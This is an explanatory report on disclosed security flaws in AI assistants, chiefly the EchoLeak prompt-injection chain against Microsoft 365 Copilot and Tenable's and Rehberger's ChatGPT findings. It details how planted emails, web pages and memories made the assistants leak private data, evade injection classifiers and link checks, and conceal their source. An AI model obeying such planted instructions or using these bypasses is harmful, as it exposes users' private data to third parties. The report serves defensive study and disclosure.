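# Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in major chatbot and video-generation products and how they were found

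## What these products consist of and what counts as a vulnerability

ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are chat assistants. A person types a request, and a large language model, a program trained to continue text, writes the answer. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora produce clips from similar written requests. Since 2023, outside researchers, ordinary users and the companies themselves have published many security flaws in these products. Some flaws let a stranger read a user's private files through the assistant. Others let people obtain forbidden content from it, and some had little to do with the model and could have occurred on any website with a login.

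A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone cross a boundary the product should enforce. Those boundaries depend on the product's parts, which include more than the model.

### One request, part by part

Suppose a user, Nina, types: "Find the email about Friday's dinner, check the restaurant's site for parking, and tell me when to leave."

The account system first confirms that the request is from Nina and determines which chats, files and linked accounts belong to her. The vendor's server then assembles the model's input. The input begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's hidden instructions. These set the assistant's manner and rules and list the tools it may use. Nina's message comes after the system prompt.

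The server may also add material from memory, the notes that an assistant keeps about a user and applies in later conversations. ChatGPT's newer memory automatically includes relevant details from summaries of earlier conversations, according to the collected ChatGPT posts of Simon Willison, a software developer who has catalogued these flaws for years. In September 2025, Claude instead began each conversation blank and searched the raw text of past chats only when the user asked, according to a finding by Shlok Khemani that Willison relayed. Either way, private data can reach the model before it opens any email. If a stranger's text gets into a note, it will also return with that note in later conversations.

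The model now needs the email but cannot open a mailbox itself, so it writes a short structured request for a tool. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the end of the text, and then the model runs again. *Issue 175*, by ngjunsiang, explains this loop for lay readers. The tool here is a connector, a link that lets the assistant read or act in another account. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic proposed in November 2024 so that outside companies could supply tools. Retrieval is the search that selects passages from Nina's mail and passes them to the model. Untrusted text gets in most easily this way, because anyone who knows her address can email her.

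Untrusted text can also come in through the restaurant's website, and browsing can send private data out. To fetch a page, the product sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. Any text can be added to the end of that address, including a line from Nina's email, and whoever runs the server can then read it in the log.

To work out a departure time, the model may write a small program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the rest of the system. Sandboxes have gained features, and by January 2026 ChatGPT's could run shell commands, install software packages and download files, as Willison reported in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (2026). A downloaded file gives the model more untrusted text to read, and any connection from the sandbox to the outside could let data out.

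The answer comes back as text with formatting marks, which the page in Nina's browser turns into headings, links and pictures. A link can leak data if she clicks it, and a picture can leak data without a click because the browser fetches it as soon as the answer appears. Vendors therefore set a content security policy, which lists the sources from which a browser may load content for the site's pages. ChatGPT also shows live previews of web code, which run in a separate sandbox so that the code cannot read ChatGPT's cookies.

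Blocking one way for data to leave a product tends to leave others open. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* describes three flaws that the security company Cato found after Microsoft had restricted image loading in the browser. The restriction did not apply to Microsoft's other services. One attack used Teams to fetch the image, another used a background service that inspects uploaded documents and visits the links in them, and the third used Copilot's code interpreter. Microsoft patched all three flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, OpenAI has tried to block many such routes at once with an optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables live browsing, agent features and file downloads.

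### Instructions and data in one stream

When the model writes Nina's answer, its input contains text from the vendor, Nina, everyone whose email the search returned, and the restaurant's web designer. The model receives all of this text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. If one of those emails contains an instruction to the assistant, nothing in the model's design prevents the model from following it.

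Databases once had a problem that looks the same. A website that looks up guests by name might paste the visitor's input into a command in SQL, the standard database language. A visitor who typed a quotation mark followed by a further command could get the database to run that command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it (`SELECT * FROM guests WHERE name = ?`) and supplies the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it only compares whatever the visitor types with the stored names.

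A language model has no separate slot of this kind. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database engine performs instructions and stores data as separate operations, whereas a model's only operation is to predict the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark outside text as data, screen the input for attacks, or train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions. These measures make attacks less likely to work, but David C objects that each imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever close this gap the way parameterised queries closed the one behind SQL injection.

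He would rather compare the model to a "confused deputy", the standard term for a high-privilege program that a low-privilege attacker tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what it can do and assume that someone will eventually mislead it. OpenAI has moved closer to this view. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective attacks resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the company calls firm guarantees "challenging" and expects years of work.

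### Three kinds of failure

Disclosures about AI products mix three sorts of failure, and headlines often call all of them "hacks". Invented cases show the differences.

Some vulnerabilities are ordinary software flaws. Suppose each of Nina's conversations has a number in its web address, and the server checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the conversation belongs to that visitor. A logged-in stranger can then read her chat by changing one digit in the address. This harms Nina and breaks the vendor's promise to keep accounts separate. The model plays no part, and a programmer can fix the flaw completely by adding the missing check.

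**Prompt injection** is text from an attacker that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user or operator. It is called indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in content that the assistant reads, such as a page, email or file. Say a stranger emails Nina a restaurant voucher with a passage in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to look up her passport number and add it to the address of a picture. When Nina asks about dinner, the assistant answers her and also follows the hidden instructions. Nina is again the victim, and she typed nothing unusual. No server check has failed, because she gave the assistant permission to read her mail. The attack crosses the boundary between her authority and a third party's words.

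A **jailbreak** is a user's request that gets a model to produce something the vendor's safety rules forbid. For example, a user who is refused instructions for making a poison might get them by disguising the request as something harmless. The attacker is also the account holder, so nobody has stolen anything from the user. Any harm falls on people outside the conversation, such as someone whose likeness appears in a generated video without consent.

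The second and third are confused most often. Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people now take the phrase to mean any trick typed into a chatbot. Willison argues that developers who think prompt injection means embarrassing output dismiss it as the model vendor's problem, then build products that leak their customers' data. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* makes the same distinction, describing the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

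Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability depends on the definition used. A jailbreak crosses a boundary that the product should enforce. OpenAI (2025) calls jailbreaks and similar lapses "AI model safety vulnerabilities" but excludes them from its policy on numbering security flaws. A real attack can also combine different kinds of vulnerability, for instance when a prompt injection collects data and an ordinary flaw in the display page leaks it.

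### The lethal trifecta

For data theft in particular, Willison offers a test that needs no knowledge of the model's insides. He asks whether the system combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry data off

He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". A system with all three is open to exfiltration, in which private data is sent out of the product to an attacker. Nina's assistant has all three because it reads her mail, strangers write to her, and the product can fetch web addresses and load pictures. If it couldn't connect to anything outside, the voucher might still spoil the answer she gets, but her passport number wouldn't leak.

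The parts can come from different suppliers. Willison's main worry about MCP is that users can create the combination themselves, for example by adding a mail connector to an assistant that can already browse. A single tool can also supply all the parts. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, which connects an assistant to the site where programmers keep their code. The server could read public issue reports that an attacker might have filed, open private code repositories, and publish proposed changes containing the private material.

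By June 2025 Willison had recorded the pattern in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Microsoft Copilot, Slack, xAI's Grok, the Claude iOS app and many others. He reports that vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send out stolen data. The model may therefore still follow an attacker's instructions as readily as before, even after the vendor calls the flaw fixed. He distrusts products that promise to filter out the attacks, because an attacker can rephrase without limit and a filter that catches 95% of attempts is a failure by the standards of web security.

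The test shows that theft is possible but not how often an attempt succeeds, which varies because a model can respond differently to the same text. It also covers only theft, and an assistant that can delete files or send messages can do damage without any data leaving. Course slides from UT Austin use a wider scheme, which they credit to OpenAI, that covers any path from an untrusted source to a "dangerous sink", meaning any tool that can change or disclose something.

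### Disclosure, and why many flaws have no number

Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report it privately and publish it after the vendor has had time to fix it. OpenAI asks finders to keep the details confidential while it works on a fix, and then agrees a publication date with them. Many vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope. OpenAI splits that scope between two public programmes, one for security and one for safety.

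Vendors normally repair an online assistant with a server-side fix, a change made on their own machines that users neither install nor see. Users are protected at once, but they have no version number to check, and outsiders cannot go back to the old version to see how serious the flaw was.

That is one reason so many of these flaws are missing from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Each entry in the catalogue has an identifier, called a CVE (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and often a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The CVE Program authorises organisations to assign the identifiers, and for most products the vendor does it. Administrators have long used CVEs to find out what they must patch. If a vendor had already repaired its own server, they had nothing to do, and cloud companies generally did not announce the flaw. Under the CVE Program's older *CVE Counting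 Rules*, one test for inclusion was whether a flaw existed only in an online service.

Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024, when Microsoft Security Response Center's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. The CVE Program had just changed its rules in the same direction. The current version, CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, recommends that a vendor assign a CVE number if a flaw could cause significant harm or if outsiders need to act on it or assess the risk. It forbids vendors to base the decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or artificial intelligence.

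OpenAI's policy of November 2025, by contrast, is that it generally assigns CVEs to software it distributes and generally does not assign them to server-side issues. This is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the rules, though "generally" leaves room for exceptions. The policy explains why Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an entry. According to *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, early versions of Atlas exposed privileged browser functions to every page under openai.com. An attacker who exploited a scripting flaw in OpenAI's forum could have used those functions to read a user's browsing history and open or close tabs. This was an ordinary software flaw, and users had to upgrade to remove it.

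Hosted products sometimes receive CVE identifiers. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 that Microsoft had assigned CVE-2026-24301 to a Copilot flaw that it fixed server-side. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to assign an identifier, or does not respond within 72 hours, the question goes to a supervising body under the CVE rules, which can have another organisation assign one.

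The resulting record is patchy. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List*, a third-party catalogue, showed two entries for OpenAI in a copy from June 2026 or later. Both were for hosted products, and the Atlas entry of 4 June was missing. Differences between vendors' CVE counts would mostly reflect their numbering policies.

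## How to read a disclosure, with a Copilot flaw as the example

In June 2025 Aim Security, an AI security start-up, published a way to steal a company's data by sending one of its employees an email. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and its public catalogue number is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft, two US government agencies, the trade press and two academics have also published accounts or assessments of it. These differ in places, so EchoLeak is good practice for reading other reports.

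The same questions suit any disclosure:

1. Which boundary did the attack cross?
2. What does the attacker need?
3. What must the victim do?
4. What did the finders demonstrate?
5. What did the vendor confirm?
6. When did the vendor learn of the flaw, and when did it fix it?
7. Did anyone exploit it?

### The boundary, and how the email got across it

Copilot answers an employee's questions from material the employee can open. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, lists the mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats as sources. Ravia led the research at Aim, which has since become part of Cato. Outsiders cannot query Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email. EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection, in which Copilot followed instructions in an outsider's email while using the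 employee's access. Copilot's file permissions worked throughout, so it read only what the employee could read, but it then sent some of that to the attacker.

An email in the inbox has no effect until Copilot retrieves it. Search systems of this kind usually convert each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Copilot would therefore retrieve a short email on one subject only for questions about that subject. Aim instead wrote a long email, which a search system would split into chunks, and repeated its instructions under headings on topics that employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved text. Aim had considered a subtler method, which was to make random character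 changes to copies of one passage so that their numbers would be spread widely. It could not tune that method without knowing how Copilot's search worked, and the plain headings were enough.

Microsoft also ran a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them from reaching the model. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Requests to gather information and send it somewhere are common in office writing, and Ravia adds that realistic examples for training such a classifier are scarce.

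The email contained instructions for the model to pick the most sensitive information it had been given and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Microsoft's filter was meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers before the employee could click them. Copilot formatted its answers in Markdown, where a link's address can come directly after its text or on a separate line, matched by a label. The filter caught the first form but missed the second, so at this stage Aim's attack needed one click from the employee.

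To remove the need for a click, Aim had the model insert a picture in the labelled form, since browsers fetch pictures automatically. The content security policy blocked this attempt because it allowed pictures only from a list of domains, mostly Microsoft's. Aim searched the list for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. SharePoint had one, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Teams had one that needed no invitation. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* identifies it as the proxy that retrieves images for link previews. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy permitted, and Teams passed it on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

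The email also told its reader never to mention it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, compares what the victim would have seen to a broken link or image.

### What the attacker needs and what the victim does

The attacker needs the employee's email address and a server that keeps a log. The email carries no malware, and Ravia reports no restriction on who sends it. Reddy and Gujral also assume that the company's spam filter lets it through. Finding the attack took far more work than using it would have. Aim co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned (*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025).

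Accounts differ on what the victim has to do. Goldman's article describes Copilot reading the message as it scans email in the background, so the email alone would be enough. According to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the victim triggers the attack by asking Copilot about something the email mentions. SecurityWeek's version is better supported because it fits the retrieval method in Ravia's write-up and because, as SC Media notes, the victim in Aim's own video types such a question.

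So "zero-click" is accurate in the sense that the employee didn't have to open the email, click anything, or do anything else beyond using Copilot normally. But an employee who never used Copilot was safe, and one who used it only for unrelated questions may have been too. Ravia's claim that the attack works without "any specific victim behavior" is a little strong, because the attacker had to guess what people would ask.

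### What Aim demonstrated

Aim showed a working attack chain against Microsoft's real product. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on "various topics", but doesn't give the number of topics or attempts.

The data at risk was whatever the model had in its context, meaning the text supplied to it when it wrote the answer. Ravia lists the chat history, documents that Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. That could include very sensitive material, but not everything the employee could open, because a file had to be in the context before the model could leak it.

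*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) offers a useful scale for this kind of evidence. Level A is an attack that researchers construct and measure under controlled conditions. Level B is security-relevant behaviour in a real, unmodified system, level C is a confirmed incident or real compromise, and level D is a hypothesis without a reproducible observation. EchoLeak fits level B because the product was real and there is no known victim. A secondary report does not raise the level of the event it describes, so the many articles on EchoLeak, which mostly repeat Aim's write-up, do not change its level.

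### What Microsoft confirmed, and when

Microsoft confirmed that the flaw existed, was critical and had been fixed. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft told customers in its advisory that the fix was server-side and they did not need to do anything. The public description is a single sentence saying that "AI command injection" in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It does not cover the individual steps in Aim's chain, so an outsider cannot tell from it which steps Microsoft blocked. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips labelled links and embedded images from incoming outside content. That would remove useful parts of the chain but leave the model unchanged.

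The EchoLeak advisory is best looked up by its CVE number, because Microsoft has reused its title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", for later flaws. These include the ones in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

The main dates are not in dispute. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* and Reddy and Gujral, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and both companies published on 11 June. The copy of Ravia's write-up on Cato's site is dated 31 May, which shows why it helps to check a page's date against other accounts. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April,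 which is consistent with some activity that spring. Gruss said the repair took five months, which he called very long for a flaw of this type. January to May is closer to four months, so he may have been counting to publication.

Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected and, according to SC Media, denied any attacks in the wild in its advisory. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) entered "none" under exploitation on 14 June 2025, but the record doesn't include its evidence. Microsoft was well placed to check, since any theft by the Teams route would have passed through its own proxy. But its statement to Goldman doesn't include what it searched or how far back it looked. Victims were unlikely to have evidence of their own because they would have seen so little. A careful reader can therefore conclude only that there was no known exploitation.

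GCVE's entry also includes an automated daily forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It puts the probability of exploitation activity in the next 30 days at about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of catalogued flaws. Microsoft had fixed the flaw for every customer long before the date of that forecast, so anyone who tried the published chain should have failed.

### Working out the score of 9.3

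Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, and most news reports repeated the number. A CVSS score is calculated by a fixed formula from a short code called a vector, so anyone can check it. Microsoft's vector begins AV:N/AC:L, which means that the attack vector is "network" and the attack complexity is "low". The table below shows all eight pairs in the code. Each value is chosen from a fixed list, and nearly all the values have a standard weight. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), chose different values for two of the pairs.

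| Part of the vector | Microsoft's choice | Weight | NIST's choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | selects the formula | Unchanged | selects the formula |
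| Confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low | 0.22 | None | 0 |
| Availability (A) | None | 0 | None | 0 |

Confidentiality, integrity and availability measure how far an attack can read data, alter it or make it unavailable. Scope records whether a flaw in one component does damage beyond the security authority that governs that component. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formulas, which first combine the three kinds of damage:

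1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

With a changed scope, the impact is:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.717

Exploitability multiplies the weights in the first four rows by a constant:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

A changed scope also adds 8% to the total:

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.292

CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.3.

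NIST published its own score a month later, on 10 July 2025. With an unchanged scope, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.595. Adding the same exploitability gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. This lowers EchoLeak's rating from "critical" to "high". Scope accounts for more of the gap than integrity, since changing scope alone would have lowered Microsoft's score to 8.2 and changing integrity alone to 8.6.

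NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) gives the reasons for NIST's lower score. The analyst could not tell whether the scope changed, because nothing identified a security boundary that the attack crossed, and found no effect on integrity. The same remark about scope appears for eleven other Microsoft flaws, so the lower score probably reflects Microsoft's one-sentence description more than any close study of Copilot. Aim's write-up does identify a boundary, which supports Microsoft's judgement that the scope changed.

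NIST's integrity rating is better supported than Microsoft's rating of "low". Aim showed data leaving the product, and its write-up contains no example of an attacker altering a file. Ravia claims a "complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity", but the attack he describes is a breach of confidentiality. The record gives no reason for Microsoft's rating, though Microsoft may have chosen "low" because the attacker can tamper with Copilot's answer.

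### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate. The closest metric is attack complexity, which can be only "low" or "high". Google Cloud's documentation defines "low" as a case where the attacker "can expect repeatable success". "High" means that success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control.

EchoLeak fits neither value well. The attacker does not control which questions the employee asks, whether the search picks up the email, or whether the model, whose output varies, follows the instructions and writes the address correctly. A scorer could choose "high" for these reasons, which would lower the score from 9.3 to 7.5 if everything else stayed the same. Another might keep "low", expecting a long email on common topics to usually work. Testing could show which rating fits better, but Aim published no success rate.

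The rate matters because the risk builds up over repeated questions. As an invented example, suppose one question in five brings up the email and the model follows the email's instructions in half of those cases, so each question has a 10% chance of leaking something. If an employee asks 20 unrelated questions while the email is in the mailbox, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. At 1% per question it would be about 18%, which would still be serious for a company with thousands of employees because the attacker can email all of them. A low rate in a published test is therefore little reassurance. A video of one successful attack is also weak evidence that the attack works reliably.

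The headline score also doesn't reflect whether a fix exists. CVSS has an optional "temporal" score that accounts for fixes and available exploit code. Microsoft's full vector lists EchoLeak as officially fixed and its exploit code as "unproven", even though Aim had demonstrated the flaw. These entries multiply the base score of 9.3 by 0.95 and 0.91, which still leaves 8.1 for a flaw that no longer exists for any customer. The formula suits software that each customer must patch, because many people remain exposed for months after an official fix.

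CVSS also doesn't count users or estimate how likely an attack is. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national incident-response centre, INCIBE-CERT, stresses that version 3.1 measures severity and should not be the only tool used to assess risk. The flaw that STAR Labs lists as CVE-2025-59252 has the same vector as EchoLeak and therefore the same score, 9.3. The scores would still be equal if an attack on one flaw worked every time and an attack on the other worked once in fifty attempts.

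### The finder's interest and the missing reproduction

Aim had a commercial interest in this disclosure. In the write-up, Ravia proposes a new class of flaw, the "LLM scope violation", in which an outsider's instructions make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia argues that the field needs the term to build protection, warns that existing public guardrails do not stop such attacks, and then offers Aim's own guardrails. Gruss told Goldman that every Fortune 500 company he knew was "terrified" of deploying AI agents.

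None of this is a reason to doubt the technical account. The steps are specific enough that Microsoft could have contradicted them, but instead it thanked Aim and repaired the product. Readers can also check parts of the account themselves, since Markdown allows both forms of link and browsers load images automatically. The commercial interest matters more for the claims that go beyond Copilot. Ravia writes that other assistants that combine a language model with untrusted text might be open to similar attacks. That is plausible, but the write-up reports tests only of Copilot. The claims about the guardrails call for the same caution, because the write-up gives no test results for them.

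Aim's claim that EchoLeak was the "first" also needs checking. *Trust No AI* (2024), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft learned of in February 2024 and fixed that July. There too, an email made Copilot collect private data and hide it in a link, but the victim had to click. Willison called EchoLeak "an extended variant" of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Aim's claim holds in a narrower form. Ravia acknowledges earlier thefts in which the user pointed the assistant at a malicious page, or in which the attacker could take only certain data. He claims that EchoLeak was the first chain in a major product that required no click and had neither of these limits.

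No independent team appears to have reproduced EchoLeak. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Aim published, so outsiders never had a vulnerable Copilot to test. A vulnerability tracker's page, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists four public exploits or proofs of concept, but two of them are large collections that link to more than 800 CVEs each. The other two had three stars or fewer on GitHub, and being listed is not evidence that the code ever worked against Copilot.

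Reddy and Gujral's paper comes closest to an outside examination, but they say they worked from public material and ran no experiments. One passage describes a table of defences as showing coverage "in our tests", while the table's caption calls it theoretical. The caption is more credible, given their statement that they ran no experiments. The study, published in the proceedings of an academic symposium in November 2025, adds analysis but no second observation of the attack. Reddy and Gujral plan to release an open-source imitation of Copilot on which others could try the method. It could show how often models follow emails of this type, but it would not contain the filters that Microsoft was running in early 2025.

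## Hidden instructions in pages, messages and links

EchoLeak reached Copilot by email. Chatbots also read web pages, search results, shared documents, pictures, their own earlier answers and the notes they keep about a user. Some also take a prompt from the link used to open them. Testers have to try each route separately because a safeguard on one often doesn't protect another.

The basic test needs no special tools. The tester puts a harmless instruction, such as a request to end with a particular word, somewhere the chatbot will read it, then asks an ordinary question and looks for that word in the answer. If it appears, the tester can then find out what private data the model can reach at that moment, whether any of it can leave the product, how much the user would notice, and whether the instruction still affects the next conversation. A test account with invented data is enough for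 all these tests.

### Tenable's seven findings in ChatGPT

The security company Tenable reported seven findings about ChatGPT in *HackedGPT* (2025). The researchers first worked out how ChatGPT browses. Its system prompt listed one command for searching the web and another for opening a page. When ChatGPT opened a page, a second model, which identified itself as SearchGPT, read it. The test account had a memory asking for emojis in every answer, but SearchGPT's answers had none. Tenable concluded that SearchGPT could not see the user's memories or the rest of the conversation. In theory this is a good design, because the model that reads strangers' text has no access to private information that it could leak.

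Tenable set up blogs with dummy content, left instructions in the comment section and asked ChatGPT for a summary. SearchGPT followed the instructions. An attacker would only need to post on a site, not own it. Tenable infers that someone could post such comments across popular blogs and news sites and reach countless users, but it reports no test on a site it didn't control. On such a site, a moderator might delete the comment, or the text SearchGPT receives might not include it.

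The comment attack works only if the victim asks about a particular page. To remove that condition, Tenable built websites on subjects so narrow that ChatGPT would have few other sources, including one about its own team, and then asked ChatGPT about those subjects. Because a page containing only instructions is unlikely to get into a search index, Tenable's server sent the instructions only to SearchGPT, which it identified from the technical details of the request, and sent everyone else an ordinary page. Checking a suspicious page in a normal browser may therefore not reveal the instructions. The attack worked, and it was zero-click because the victim only had to ask a question. Tenable did not test it on a popular subject, where the attacker's site would have to outrank established ones.

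At this stage the attacker controlled only SearchGPT, which was separated from ChatGPT and had no private data. But SearchGPT's answer becomes part of the conversation, and ChatGPT, which did have private data, reads the whole conversation before its next reply. Tenable had SearchGPT end its answer with instructions addressed to ChatGPT, and hid them from the user through a fault in the way ChatGPT's page displayed blocks of code. When the user sent a follow-up message, ChatGPT followed the instructions as if they were its own earlier words.

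Tenable still needed a way to send the stolen data out of ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT showed a link or loaded a picture, it sent the address to a check called `url_safe`, which accepted anything on bing.com. Each Bing search result has a bing.com address that forwards the visitor to the listed site, so any site in Bing's index has an address that passes the check. These addresses are fixed, so an attacker cannot add stolen text to the end of one. Tenable therefore put a separate page in Bing's index for each letter of the alphabet and had ChatGPT load the pages in the order that spelled out the data.

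The two remaining findings are a link that fills in a prompt and sends it, and instructions stored in ChatGPT's memory. Both come up again below because other researchers also found them.

### What OpenAI fixed

Tenable did most of this research on GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Tenable reports that several of the attacks still worked on it. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that OpenAI had patched some of the vulnerabilities by then. Neither account lists which ones, but Tenable's published demonstrations and separate advisories make it possible to work out some of them.

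| Finding | Demonstrated on GPT-5 | Repair on record |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a blog comment | Yes | None stated |
| Instructions in a search result | Yes | None stated |
| Link that sends a prompt | No | July 2025, after a first fix failed |
| Bing addresses that pass the link check | Yes | Stricter link check around August 2025 |
| Instructions passed from SearchGPT to ChatGPT | Yes | None stated |
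| Text hidden from the user | Yes | None stated |
| Instructions planted in memory | No, only on GPT-4o | None stated |

A "no" in the middle column means that Tenable showed no GPT-5 demonstration, which is different from showing that the attack failed.

For the Bing row, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) gives 10 December 2024 as the date of the report to OpenAI and calls the flaw unresolved. It lists six requests for an update up to 4 March 2025, and the only response it records is that another person was added to the conversation. Tenable also credits Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who had presented a similar bypass at the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2024. In 2025 Rehberger published another bypass on his blog, Embrace The Red, in *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. He had found two domains that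 the url_safe check accepted and whose server logs he could read, and he asked OpenAI to publish its list of accepted domains.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes the later repair. Rehberger reports that around August 2025 OpenAI stopped the attacks he had presented. OpenAI now runs its own web crawler, and ChatGPT freely opens addresses that the crawler has already found but treats an address the model has just composed as unsafe. This makes sense as a defence, because an address ending in Nina's passport number would not have existed before the theft. Tenable's GPT-5 demonstration of the Bing bypass may be older than the repair, since GPT-5 also came out in August 2025 and Tenable does not date its retests.

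Rehberger does not regard the problem as solved, and he notes that OpenAI acknowledges the remaining gap in its paper. If the crawler already knows one page for each letter and digit, a model can still spell out text by visiting those pages in order. A six-digit login code would take six visits. Browsers make this less reliable because they keep copies of pages they have loaded and may not request the same page twice. In Tenable's example, an attacker trying to extract "Hello" would receive "Helo" if the browser reused its copy of the page for the second L. Rehberger suggests enforcing this limit by preventing the assistant from visiting the same address more than once in a session. The new check also does not prevent the injection itself, so a planted instruction may still change an answer even when no data can leak.

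### Memory, and why an attack can outlast the conversation

An injection ordinarily ends with the conversation it entered, but one that gets into memory comes back in later conversations.

In May 2024, shortly after ChatGPT gained its memory feature, Rehberger showed that outside text could make it save memories. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, he tried three sources. When he referred to a Google document in a chat, ChatGPT saved a memory for each item on the document's list. An uploaded picture also made it save memories. When he had ChatGPT browse to his web page, it fetched the page but at first saved nothing. He suspected a fixed rule against using tools once outside text was in the conversation, but further attempts ruled that out. Combining the memory request with another tool worked two or three times, though not reliably. A simple injection could also delete all of a user's memories.

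OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that an outsider was altering data in the user's profile, which he considers a plain breach of integrity. His objection is sound, because the outsider changed the user's data when the user had asked only for a document to be read.

In June 2024, Rehberger sent OpenAI a stronger demonstration using ChatGPT's Mac app, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. OpenAI had introduced `url_safe` in December 2023, but only on the website, so the Mac app still loaded pictures from anywhere. Rehberger's web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to add an invisible picture to each answer, with the conversation in the picture's address. After the victim opened the page in ChatGPT once, Rehberger's server received everything the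 victim typed and every reply, in new conversations as well as the existing one.

OpenAI fixed this in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247 of the app, which users had to install. The fix blocked the pictures, but web pages and documents could still write memories, as Rehberger stressed when he published. Planting a memory had been classed as a "model safety" matter in May, and became part of a security flaw in September once it was combined with a way to send data out. Blocking that route stops theft, but a planted memory can still do other damage. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes one that made ChatGPT refuse to work in every conversation until the user removed it.

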